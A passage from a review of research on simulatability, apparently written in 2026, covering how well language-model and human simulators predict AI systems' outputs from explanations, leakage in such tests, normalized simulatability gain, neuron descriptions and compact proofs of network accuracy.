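The simulator did best with non-negative matrix factorization, and did worse with two other methods than with no explanation. But when it saw the real names of the professions, explanations overall made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that the simulator was ignoring the concepts and just classifying the texts, so they ran versions that replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0" and so on, and there explanations clearly helped.

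In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, revisited both findings in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They recovered the broad ranking of methods with different networks and a different simulator. They then tried four simulators on six datasets and added two other kinds of explanation: weights for individual words and written reasons.

Their simplest test gave the simulator only the task and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Let *c* be the share of the network's correct outputs that a simulator matches and *e* the share of its errors. If the test has equal numbers of correct outputs and errors, the score is (*c* + *e*) / 2. A simulator that always gives the correct answer has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, and scores 0.5. Since *c* can't exceed 1, a score of 0.7 requires *e*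 to be at least 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4, so these simulators matched at least 40 per cent of the network's errors without any information about the network.

Knowing the correct answers can't account for that. The simulators must have made many of the same mistakes as the model, perhaps because some texts mislead any reader or because some of the recorded answers were wrong. The formula at the start of this section assumed that the officer does equally well on the applicants the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong, which fails here. Balancing right and wrong outputs cancels the advantage simulators get from knowing the task, but they still benefit from finding the same cases hard as the model does.

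On IMDB film reviews, the simulators followed the correct answers. When given only the class names, every simulator agreed with the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Across the versions of the test, the simulators agreed with the network only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, even when they had just seen examples of its errors.

Explanations added little to the simulators' scores. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised scores by one to three percentage points over the same test without them. Written reasons did not reliably raise any simulator's scores, and word weights helped only one simulator. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, usually did worse with explanations than without. It was also the weakest of the four, so its results may reflect its own limits.

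Small gains could mean that the explanations were poor, and Poché and colleagues concede that their results don't prove that simulators ignored them. But the quality of an explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test that involved classifying dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as words that counted against someone being a dentist. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with both. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed with that classifier, generally lowered its scores. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators found the task harder to solve themselves.

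### Hidden names and an explanation that reveals them

Hiding the class names should have fixed this, because a simulator can't answer "Class_0" until it works out what Class_0 means. To check, the 2026 team built a deliberately useless explanation, with one concept for each class and the class name as the concept's description. With real names visible, this amounted to saying that the network predicts "surgeon" because of surgeon, and it brought no significant gain over having no explanation (0.002).

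When the class names were hidden, it beat every real method because it identified Class_0 as surgeon, which let the simulator go back to classifying the texts itself. Its average score was 0.138 above the score with no explanation and 0.022 above the score with the best real method.

The best real method had therefore gained about 0.12 over no explanation, and much of that gain could have come from the same leakage. Words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" identify the dentists' class almost as well as its name does. These results don't separate the gain due to leakage from the gain due to real information about the network, but they undermine the 2025 evidence that concepts help simulators when names are hidden. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because any close synonym would still give them away.

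### What a simulation test has to control for

The useless explanation serves as a placebo, like the random bars in the Airbnb study. A simulation test needs a similar placebo and a condition that presents the same cases without explanations. It also needs to measure how well the simulator does with no information about the model. Without that baseline, an agreement of 0.7 could come from studying the model or from sharing its mistakes.

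Studies should also report agreement on the model's correct outputs separately from agreement on its errors. If a simulator matches 90 per cent of a loan model's correct outputs and 50 per cent of its wrong ones, it scores 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of each. On ordinary applicants, if the model is right about 95 per cent of the time, it scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.88. The mortgage broker needs the second figure. Someone who wants to know whether people have learned anything specific to this model should look first at the 50 per cent, which a single overall score does not show.

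Poché and colleagues recommend choosing even more cases that the model got wrong, and tasks that are new or hard enough that the simulator can't easily solve them. They also recommend including a leaking explanation for comparison, reporting results for each of several simulators, and giving the size of every gain as well as its statistical significance. Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step, so much larger models might behave differently. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also solve more of the tasks unaided.

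Another option is to ask questions that have no correct answer. Mills and colleagues did this with yes/no questions on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The simulator, GPT-4, saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, but no explanation of the answer it had to predict. Many test questions contained details that hadn't appeared in the examples. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation they tried improved GPT-4's predictions compared with showing it the same examples without explanations. The two models they explained were small ones from 2023. Also, a question with no correct answer can still have a popular one, so a simulator that tends to give popular answers may do well by answering the question itself.

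### Do language-model simulators predict human results?

The case for using language models as simulators rests partly on *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which replaced the participants in an earlier study with seven language models. The original participants read explanations from an app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit or whether a chemical was safe. They rated the explanations, predicted the app's outputs and said how confident they were. The two best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical outcomes. They did best on predicting the outputs and worst on confidence. This is encouraging for simulation tests, but it is a single study with two similar kinds of explanation, and the language models may have seen the earlier study's results in their training data. *ConSim* cites it in support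 of automated tests but acknowledges that nobody has shown that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order as language models do.

Case-by-case comparisons are less favourable. Three of the researchers who developed leakage-adjusted simulatability acted as simulators themselves on 600 cases. They agreed with T5 fairly well about which explanations leaked (a rank correlation of 0.53) but much less about which ones helped (0.29). Explanations corrected T5's wrong prediction in 159 cases, but corrected the researchers' predictions in only 50 of those. In most of the others, the explanation made no difference to the researchers, often because they could already predict the output from the input.

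Explanations can also help people and language models by different amounts. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave a counterfactual test to 28 volunteers and two language models. Explanations raised the volunteers' agreement from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, the weaker language model's by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. On the questions that both people and a language model answered, their yes/no predictions matched only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

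These gains aren't directly comparable, because the language models could decline to answer, which was marked wrong, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions the weaker model answered from 57 to 91 per cent, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84 to 88 per cent. Most of its apparent gain therefore came from answering more often. The volunteers also became more confident, by more than a point on a five-point scale, but their predictions hardly improved.

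## 2023 to 2026, predicting language models from their own explanations

The volunteers in Hong and Roth's test read explanations written by the same language model whose answers they had to predict. Researchers call these self-explanations. A printed decision tree is the model itself, so anyone who follows it can see how the output arises, but a self-explanation is more output from the network and may have little to do with what produced the answer. Its faithfulness is how well it reflects what produced the answer.

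*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check faithfulness directly. Earlier researchers supplied a known cause by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer, and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this works only on models that are influenced by hints, and newer models seldom are. A simulation test avoids both problems because it compares predictions with what the model does next. It also costs little to run when language models make the predictions.

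### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

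Chen and colleagues used a counterfactual simulation test, in which a person infers a model's answers to several related questions from the model's explanation. They called the property it measures counterfactual simulatability. The test excludes questions that the explanation doesn't settle, and C* denotes the set of remaining questions.

- Precision is the share of C* on which the person's inference matches the model's actual answer.
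- Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in C*.

"Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions. It is also false, but neither generality nor precision measures truth. A model that consistently answered as if no human ate meat would get a perfect score for precision.

People often have to add their own knowledge to predict a model's answer from its explanation. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader should infer that the model would answer yes when asked whether pigs can. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores would answer no, and would score lower on precision even though its answer was consistent with its explanation.

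Earlier researchers usually counted an explanation as faithful if some program could predict the model's outputs from it. Chen and colleagues point out that a network's raw weights are then a perfectly faithful explanation, since a computer can run them, even though a human simulator cannot use them. They treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person. Scorzato's dilemma about tools arises for the same reason, because a second copy of a network predicts the first one perfectly.

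Their scores are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision averaged 79.8 per cent on yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and 89.0 per cent on guessing which of two replies people had preferred. The models were right 75.9 per cent of the time on the first task and 66.7 per cent on the second, so precision was higher on the task where they were less accurate. This comparison is limited, however, because people predicted the models' answers on the first task and GPT-4 predicted them on the second.

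The measure detected bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. But precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found an explanation (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like might therefore not make the model easier to predict.

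Precision has no baseline, because nobody took the same test without the explanation.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues added the baseline. They tested 18 models, from a very small version of Qwen 3 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in January 2026. Each model judged cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. The researchers formed 7,000 pairs by matching each case with another from the same dataset that usually differed in no more than two facts. Using existing cases avoided the absurd ones that editing can create, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40.

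Five language models acted as simulators. They saw the first case and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. Let *A*₀ be their agreement with the model without the explanation and *A*₁ their agreement with it. Normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

The denominator is the largest possible improvement. NSG is 1 if the explanations eliminate every wrong prediction, 0 if they make no overall difference, and negative if they make predictions less accurate overall.

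The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column is each model's own accuracy on the six datasets that have a ground truth.

| Model | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation | NSG | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
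| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 67.2% |

Every model's explanations helped on average. But Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.2 have almost the same NSG, although GPT-5.2 was right in about two-thirds of the cases and Gemma in only about half. Someone choosing between them for diagnosis couldn't tell from the NSG which is more often right.

Some failures don't show in the averages. NSG was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes data but only 6.0 per cent on dilemmas about self-driving cars, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4 per cent). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car carrying four men hit a barrier instead of swerving into four women who were crossing on a red light. It explained that a car should generally keep its course. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Across the ten models with a reported figure, between 6 and 15 per cent of explanations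 left all five simulators with the wrong prediction.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. A simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 per cent. The measured figure was 35.6 per cent, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### The same formula with a different reference

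NSG is closely related to δ, the learner's error after receiving information divided by the error before. Take the simulator as the learner, and count as an error every prediction that differs from the model's output. The error is then 1 − *A*₀ before the explanation and 1 − *A*₁ after it, so

δ = (1 − *A*₁) / (1 − *A*₀)

and

1 − δ = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀) = NSG.

For Gemma 3 27B, the error fell from 28.99 to 18.86 per cent. That makes δ 0.65 and NSG 0.35. (Mayne and colleagues average the five simulators' agreement before dividing, so this is the δ of the group's average error.)

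If the learner's answers are compared with the ground truth instead of the model's output, the same formula measures whether they became more accurate. Suppose a loan officer is predicting the outputs of a model that is right about 60 of 100 applicants. Before she sees an explanation, her guesses match 70 of its outputs and would be the right decision for 75 applicants. Afterwards, they match 98 outputs, so they would be right for between 58 and 62 applicants.

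| Reference | Errors before | Errors after | δ | 1 − δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Ground truth | 25 | 38 to 42 | 1.52 to 1.68 | −0.52 to −0.68 |

The guesses are the same in both rows, but the explanation is nearly perfect by one reference and harmful by the other. In real use the harm isn't inevitable, because an officer who can predict the model's output can still decide differently.

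Like δ, NSG depends on the starting error. As a simulator, Qwen 3 32B agreed with the models 65.0 per cent of the time without explanations, and explanations raised that by 11.9 points. GPT-5 mini started at 77.9 per cent and gained about five points. Dividing each gain by the room for improvement narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. The NSG is about 34 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 24 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

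### A wrong answer, correctly predicted

A successful prediction of a model's output can leave open why the model gave it, as a pair of cases from Mayne and colleagues' study shows. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. She was in her thirties with a bachelor's degree, an entry-level job and low pay, and had been there for less than three years. GPT-5.2 explained its judgment mainly by her short time at the company, while Sonnet mainly cited her pay and position, which were low for someone of her age and education.

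The second employee was the same except that she had a postgraduate degree and had worked there for three to five years. Given GPT-5.2's explanation, all five simulators predicted that GPT-5.2 would now expect her to stay. Given Sonnet's, all five predicted that Sonnet would still expect her to leave. Both predictions were correct. When the researchers swapped the explanations, the simulators got both models wrong.

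The dataset records a single outcome for each employee, so one of these correctly predicted answers was wrong. Readers can't tell which from the simulation scores. The mistake doesn't count against the explanation, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should predict that answer. A manager can use both explanations to predict whom the software will flag, but to predict who will resign, the manager also needs to know how accurate the models are. On this dataset, Sonnet was right only 36.8 per cent of the time.

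Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) openly accept this separation in *Self-CTRL*. They imagine a language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a poor policy, but an accurate statement of it helps an auditor work out which harmless requests the model would refuse and which dangerous ones it would answer.

### How much comes from the model itself

The research on shortcuts and leakage had shown that an explanation could help a simulator without containing anything specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

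| Family explained | NSG, own explanations | NSG, other families' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small, since roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model had written the explanation. Models that give the same answer may often have similar reasons, so the borrowed explanations could be accurate too. But some of the benefit may come from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict that an answer would change when it didn't. One simulator, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same when it had no explanations,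 and in 18.2 per cent when it had them.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern in June with a different task. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, using 1,204 pairs of questions. Some explanations came from the models themselves, and others came from feature attribution, which alters parts of a passage, measures how much the answer changes, and reports the parts that mattered most. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that exactly matched the models' answers.

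| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words together | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Model's reason, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

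A plain template that quoted one sentence from the passage helped much more than the models' own after-the-fact reasons. Fluent wording did not make the attributions more useful.

The step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value wasn't specific to the model. Llama's reasoning raised the simulator's agreement with Llama by 24.0 points and its agreement with the other two models by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed. The simulator then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer when asked when the Eastern office was founded. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

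The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not extend to other tasks. Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and reasons given after it. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen models and found that explanations addressed to the user were more useful for predicting the models' answers than the reasoning, which was more than five times as long. Reasoning may help more with the passage questions because it often covers facts that the next question is also about.

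### The choice of follow-up question

In their January study, Hong and Roth varied the follow-up questions for which simulators had to predict the model's answers. Language models generated some of these questions. Others made one controlled change, such as reversing an assumption, replacing a key term, changing "all" to "some", or adding a relevant fact.

The choice of follow-up question affected the 28 volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanations did. Without explanations, they predicted GPT-4's answer 36 per cent of the time when the follow-up reversed an assumption, and 82 per cent of the time when it changed a word such as "all". Explanations changed the score for each type of follow-up by between −2 and +6 percentage points, with only 100 predictions per type. A researcher could therefore make a model look predictable or unpredictable by choosing the questions.

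The volunteers' notes give some idea of why explanations helped so little. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the follow-up. They had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. A persuasive detail could also lead them to abandon a correct prediction.

The study also measured how often machine simulators repeated GPT-4's original answer. When that answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up question, explanations reduced repetition by 20 to 30 percentage points. Hong and Roth treat this as a correction, but a simulator has to match GPT-4's answer whether or not it is correct, so dropping a wrong answer helps only if GPT-4 also gives a different answer to the follow-up.

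### Whether prediction shows faithfulness

Mayne and colleagues hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If so, an explanation that doesn't help is probably not faithful. Using the gain in prediction accuracy to measure faithfulness also requires the converse, that an explanation that helps is faithful. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) makes the same assumption when it uses a language model's simulation accuracy as its quantitative measure of faithfulness.

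An explanation can predict a model's decisions and still be wrong about their cause, as when it mentions only income but predicts a lender that uses only postcodes. Changing an applicant's income but not their postcode would expose the error, although real records contain few applicants whose income is unusual for their postcode. Mayne and colleagues avoided absurd edits by drawing test cases from real data, but this also makes it harder to separate causes that usually occur together.

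Hong and Roth write in their January paper that an explanation can improve prediction even if it is a justification made up after the fact, and they do not claim faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also treats faithfulness, usefulness and plausibility as separate qualities that no single measure covers.

Other researchers have begun to train models on simulation scores, which makes it more important to know whether those scores measure interpretability. The simulator's instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a warning that the model is often wrong, so predicting the correct answer will not work. Pres and colleagues trained a small Llama model to state rules that matched its behaviour. An outside model could then use the stated rules to predict 92 per cent of its refusals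 and answers, up from 36 per cent before training. When they instead trained the model's behaviour to fit its stated rules, failures on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent. Training can therefore make an explanation and behaviour agree by correcting either one, but only changing the behaviour made the model safer.

In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests alter the input and compare the outputs, on the assumption that similar inputs lead to similar answers only if the reasoning is similar. That assumption fails for language models, which may give different answers to the same question, change an answer because of a missing comma, or ignore the input and answer from what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt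 that a model has any access to the process behind its answers.

They set simulatability aside because they saw it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their criticism doesn't address simulatability directly, though parts of the criticism still apply. Mayne and colleagues can answer some of these points. They estimated the effect of inconsistent answers, used existing cases instead of invented ones for most datasets, and found similar gains with three differently worded prompts. Their comparison of models' own explanations with those from other models also provides some evidence of self-knowledge, although the advantage was only two to four points.

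Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations are actionable, meaning that they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them. They call this "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. A doctor could use a list of evidence for and against a diagnosis this way even if the model reached its answer by another route. The need for faithfulness therefore depends on the action, and is much greater for someone repairing the model than for someone who can check the argument independently.

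Karvonen and colleagues make a narrower claim for prediction, treating an explanation as a statement about behaviour that experiments can test, not as an account of the computation inside the model. They searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour, such as a model replacing a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, then edited the prompts to find the cause. They also used the results to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Training made the models much better at this, even on prompts from a source not used in training. Training models to explain the behaviour in words gave weaker, mixed results, so a model may learn to predict its own behaviour without learning to explain it equally well.

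## 2023 to 2026, testing accounts of a network's inner workings

Even if a model can predict its own behaviour, people may learn nothing about the computation that produces it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation from the network's internal activity and weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways an account of a network can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. If a person sorts fruit into the same groups as a program but uses a different method, that method is only behaviourally faithful to the program.

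An account can match a network's steps even when the network's answers are wrong, so anyone testing claims about a network's parts again has to choose between agreement with the network and accuracy.

### Predicting a neuron's activity

A neuron in a language model produces a number, its activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) applied forward simulation to single neurons in three steps.

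1. GPT-4 sees some texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what makes the neuron fire.
2. A simulator sees the description and a set of texts without the activations, and guesses the activation on every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

Here is an invented neuron with two rival descriptions.

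| Token | Real activation | Guess from "years" | Guess from "place names" |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1998 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| near | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The description "years" scores 0.97 and "place names" scores 0. "Years" misses the neuron's weak response to "Paris", but this barely lowers its score because the strong response to "1998" dominates the correlation. The score is the loan officer's *s* applied to a neuron. There is no ground truth for how strongly a neuron should fire, so the score can only measure how well the predicted responses agree with the actual ones.

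Bills and colleagues described about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only about 1,700 descriptions, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8, the level at which they considered that a description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, reproduced in AI Singapore's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description, when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and when the researchers changed the design of the network they were describing.

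### High scores and stricter tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, retested 300 of the 1,700 best descriptions. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether those places fitted the description.

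On average, the 300 neurons fired on 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50 per cent of the phrases they fired on matched the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. The descriptions scored 0.56 on a measure that combines the two rates, while descriptions paired with neurons at random scored zero, so the descriptions did carry some information. But the original score did not predict how well a description did on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). Because all 300 had high original scores, this doesn't show that the score fails to separate good descriptions from terrible ones.

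Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The scoring used the five texts that made the neuron fire most strongly and five random ones. The mistake shows up only if one of these texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, so the description will almost always score perfectly even though it is wrong about one of the two years.

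They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They swapped activations in sets of neurons for tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions generally had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. They did have more effect on number tasks, but even there, choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked far better. Swapping a single neuron's activation never changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

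This test is hard to pass. If a network represents a year across hundreds of neurons, changing one neuron may have no effect even though the description of when it fires is correct. Still, these descriptions would have been little help to anyone who wanted to edit the model.

Opinion about neurons has changed since the OpenAI project published its results. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that the project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. The two figures come from different measures, and Cammarata says the newer one depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and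 colleagues (2026), uses simulation as one of four tests of a description.

A description that predicts when a neuron fires can also miss what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated contexts, the authorship of a Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of the texts that make this neuron fire doesn't mention John. A better description of the same kind could conceivably let a simulator predict the neuron's activity well without showing what the neuron contributes to the answer.

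Being able to read individual neurons also doesn't make an account of the whole network short. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within a family, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

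### Proving how accurate a network is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judged an account of a whole network by what they could prove with it. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the roughly 16.8 million (64⁴) possible inputs.

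A simulation test would be nearly useless here. Anyone who knows the task can match the network's output 99.92 per cent of the time by naming the largest number, without having seen the network's weights.

The researchers found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 31, 30, 5 and 5, then 31 gets roughly 77 per cent of the attention and 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the network outputs 31. The order of the numbers has little effect. This account is short enough for a person to work through from memory, as Barnett's theory simulatability requires, but its brevity doesn't show how much of the network's accuracy it explains.

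Gross and colleagues wrote proofs in two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. The second is the calculation itself, and the number of operations it takes is a good measure of the proof's length. Wherever the account of the network's inner workings leaves something out, the researchers assume the worst possible value, so the result is a lower bound on accuracy.

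The longest proof runs the network on every input and uses no understanding of how it works. A shorter one uses the fact that the network consists of a few separate paths. For this design, it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), because a network that gets the relevant simple inputs right must also get the more complicated ones right. Even shorter proofs use the finding about size to treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

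| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for parts that vary together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the lower guarantees reflect only what the researchers couldn't explain or couldn't check with little computation.

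A shorter proof can fail to guarantee that a network is right even when it is. Suppose the network is right whenever the contributions of two parts add up to more than zero. The contributions are 5 and −3 on one input and −1 and 4 on another, so the totals are 2 and 3 and the network is right both times. A shorter proof might add the lowest value of each part, −1 and −3, to get −4. That combination never occurs, but the proof can't rule it out, so it can't guarantee that the network is right on either input. The correction missing from the last row of the table reduces this problem by grouping contributions that rise and fall together.

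Among proofs of equal length, better accounts of the network gave better guarantees of its accuracy. Some of the short proofs approximate the network's attention by a single pattern, based on the size of the number. The closer this approximation was to a particular network's actual attention, the higher the guarantee tended to be, although in the clearest case this explained only about 41 per cent of the variation. To compare networks, the researchers divide the guarantee by the true accuracy. A ratio near 1 is evidence of a good account if the proof is short, but a long proof may reach that ratio just by running the network on every input.

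This method is hard to use on larger models mainly because small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest estimating typical errors instead of the worst ones. That would make larger networks easier to handle but would no longer give the same kind of guarantee.

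Gross and colleagues also checked the technique on 604 further networks with inputs of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to test any account of a network's mechanism, however researchers obtained it. A program takes the weights and the account and returns the best guarantee it can, so the test rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The paper cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as later work on the method.

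### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Most claims about large models fall far short of proof. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues propose three standards borrowed from the natural sciences. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a targeted experiment could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and when the inputs change somewhat. It should also be predictive, meaning researchers can use it to predict what the model will do under untested conditions.

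Their example is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish using the masculine "El doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that fires before each masculine word might respond to doctors, in which case the program infers sex from profession, or to men, in which case it uses the masculine correctly. Both readings fit all the data and are reproducible on it. They differ only on cases missing from the data, such as a woman who is a doctor. The neuron for "2000 and 2001" got its perfect score because the test texts likewise left out the case that would have exposed the error.

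Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, and none meets all three standards. Probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a network's activity, gets one yes and two maybes. Maps of a network's attention fail all three. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, fail on reproducibility and get a maybe on the other two. The evidence includes a pattern for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that no longer worked on ordinary web text. The ratings are judgments based on earlier work, and another researcher might well change some of the maybes.

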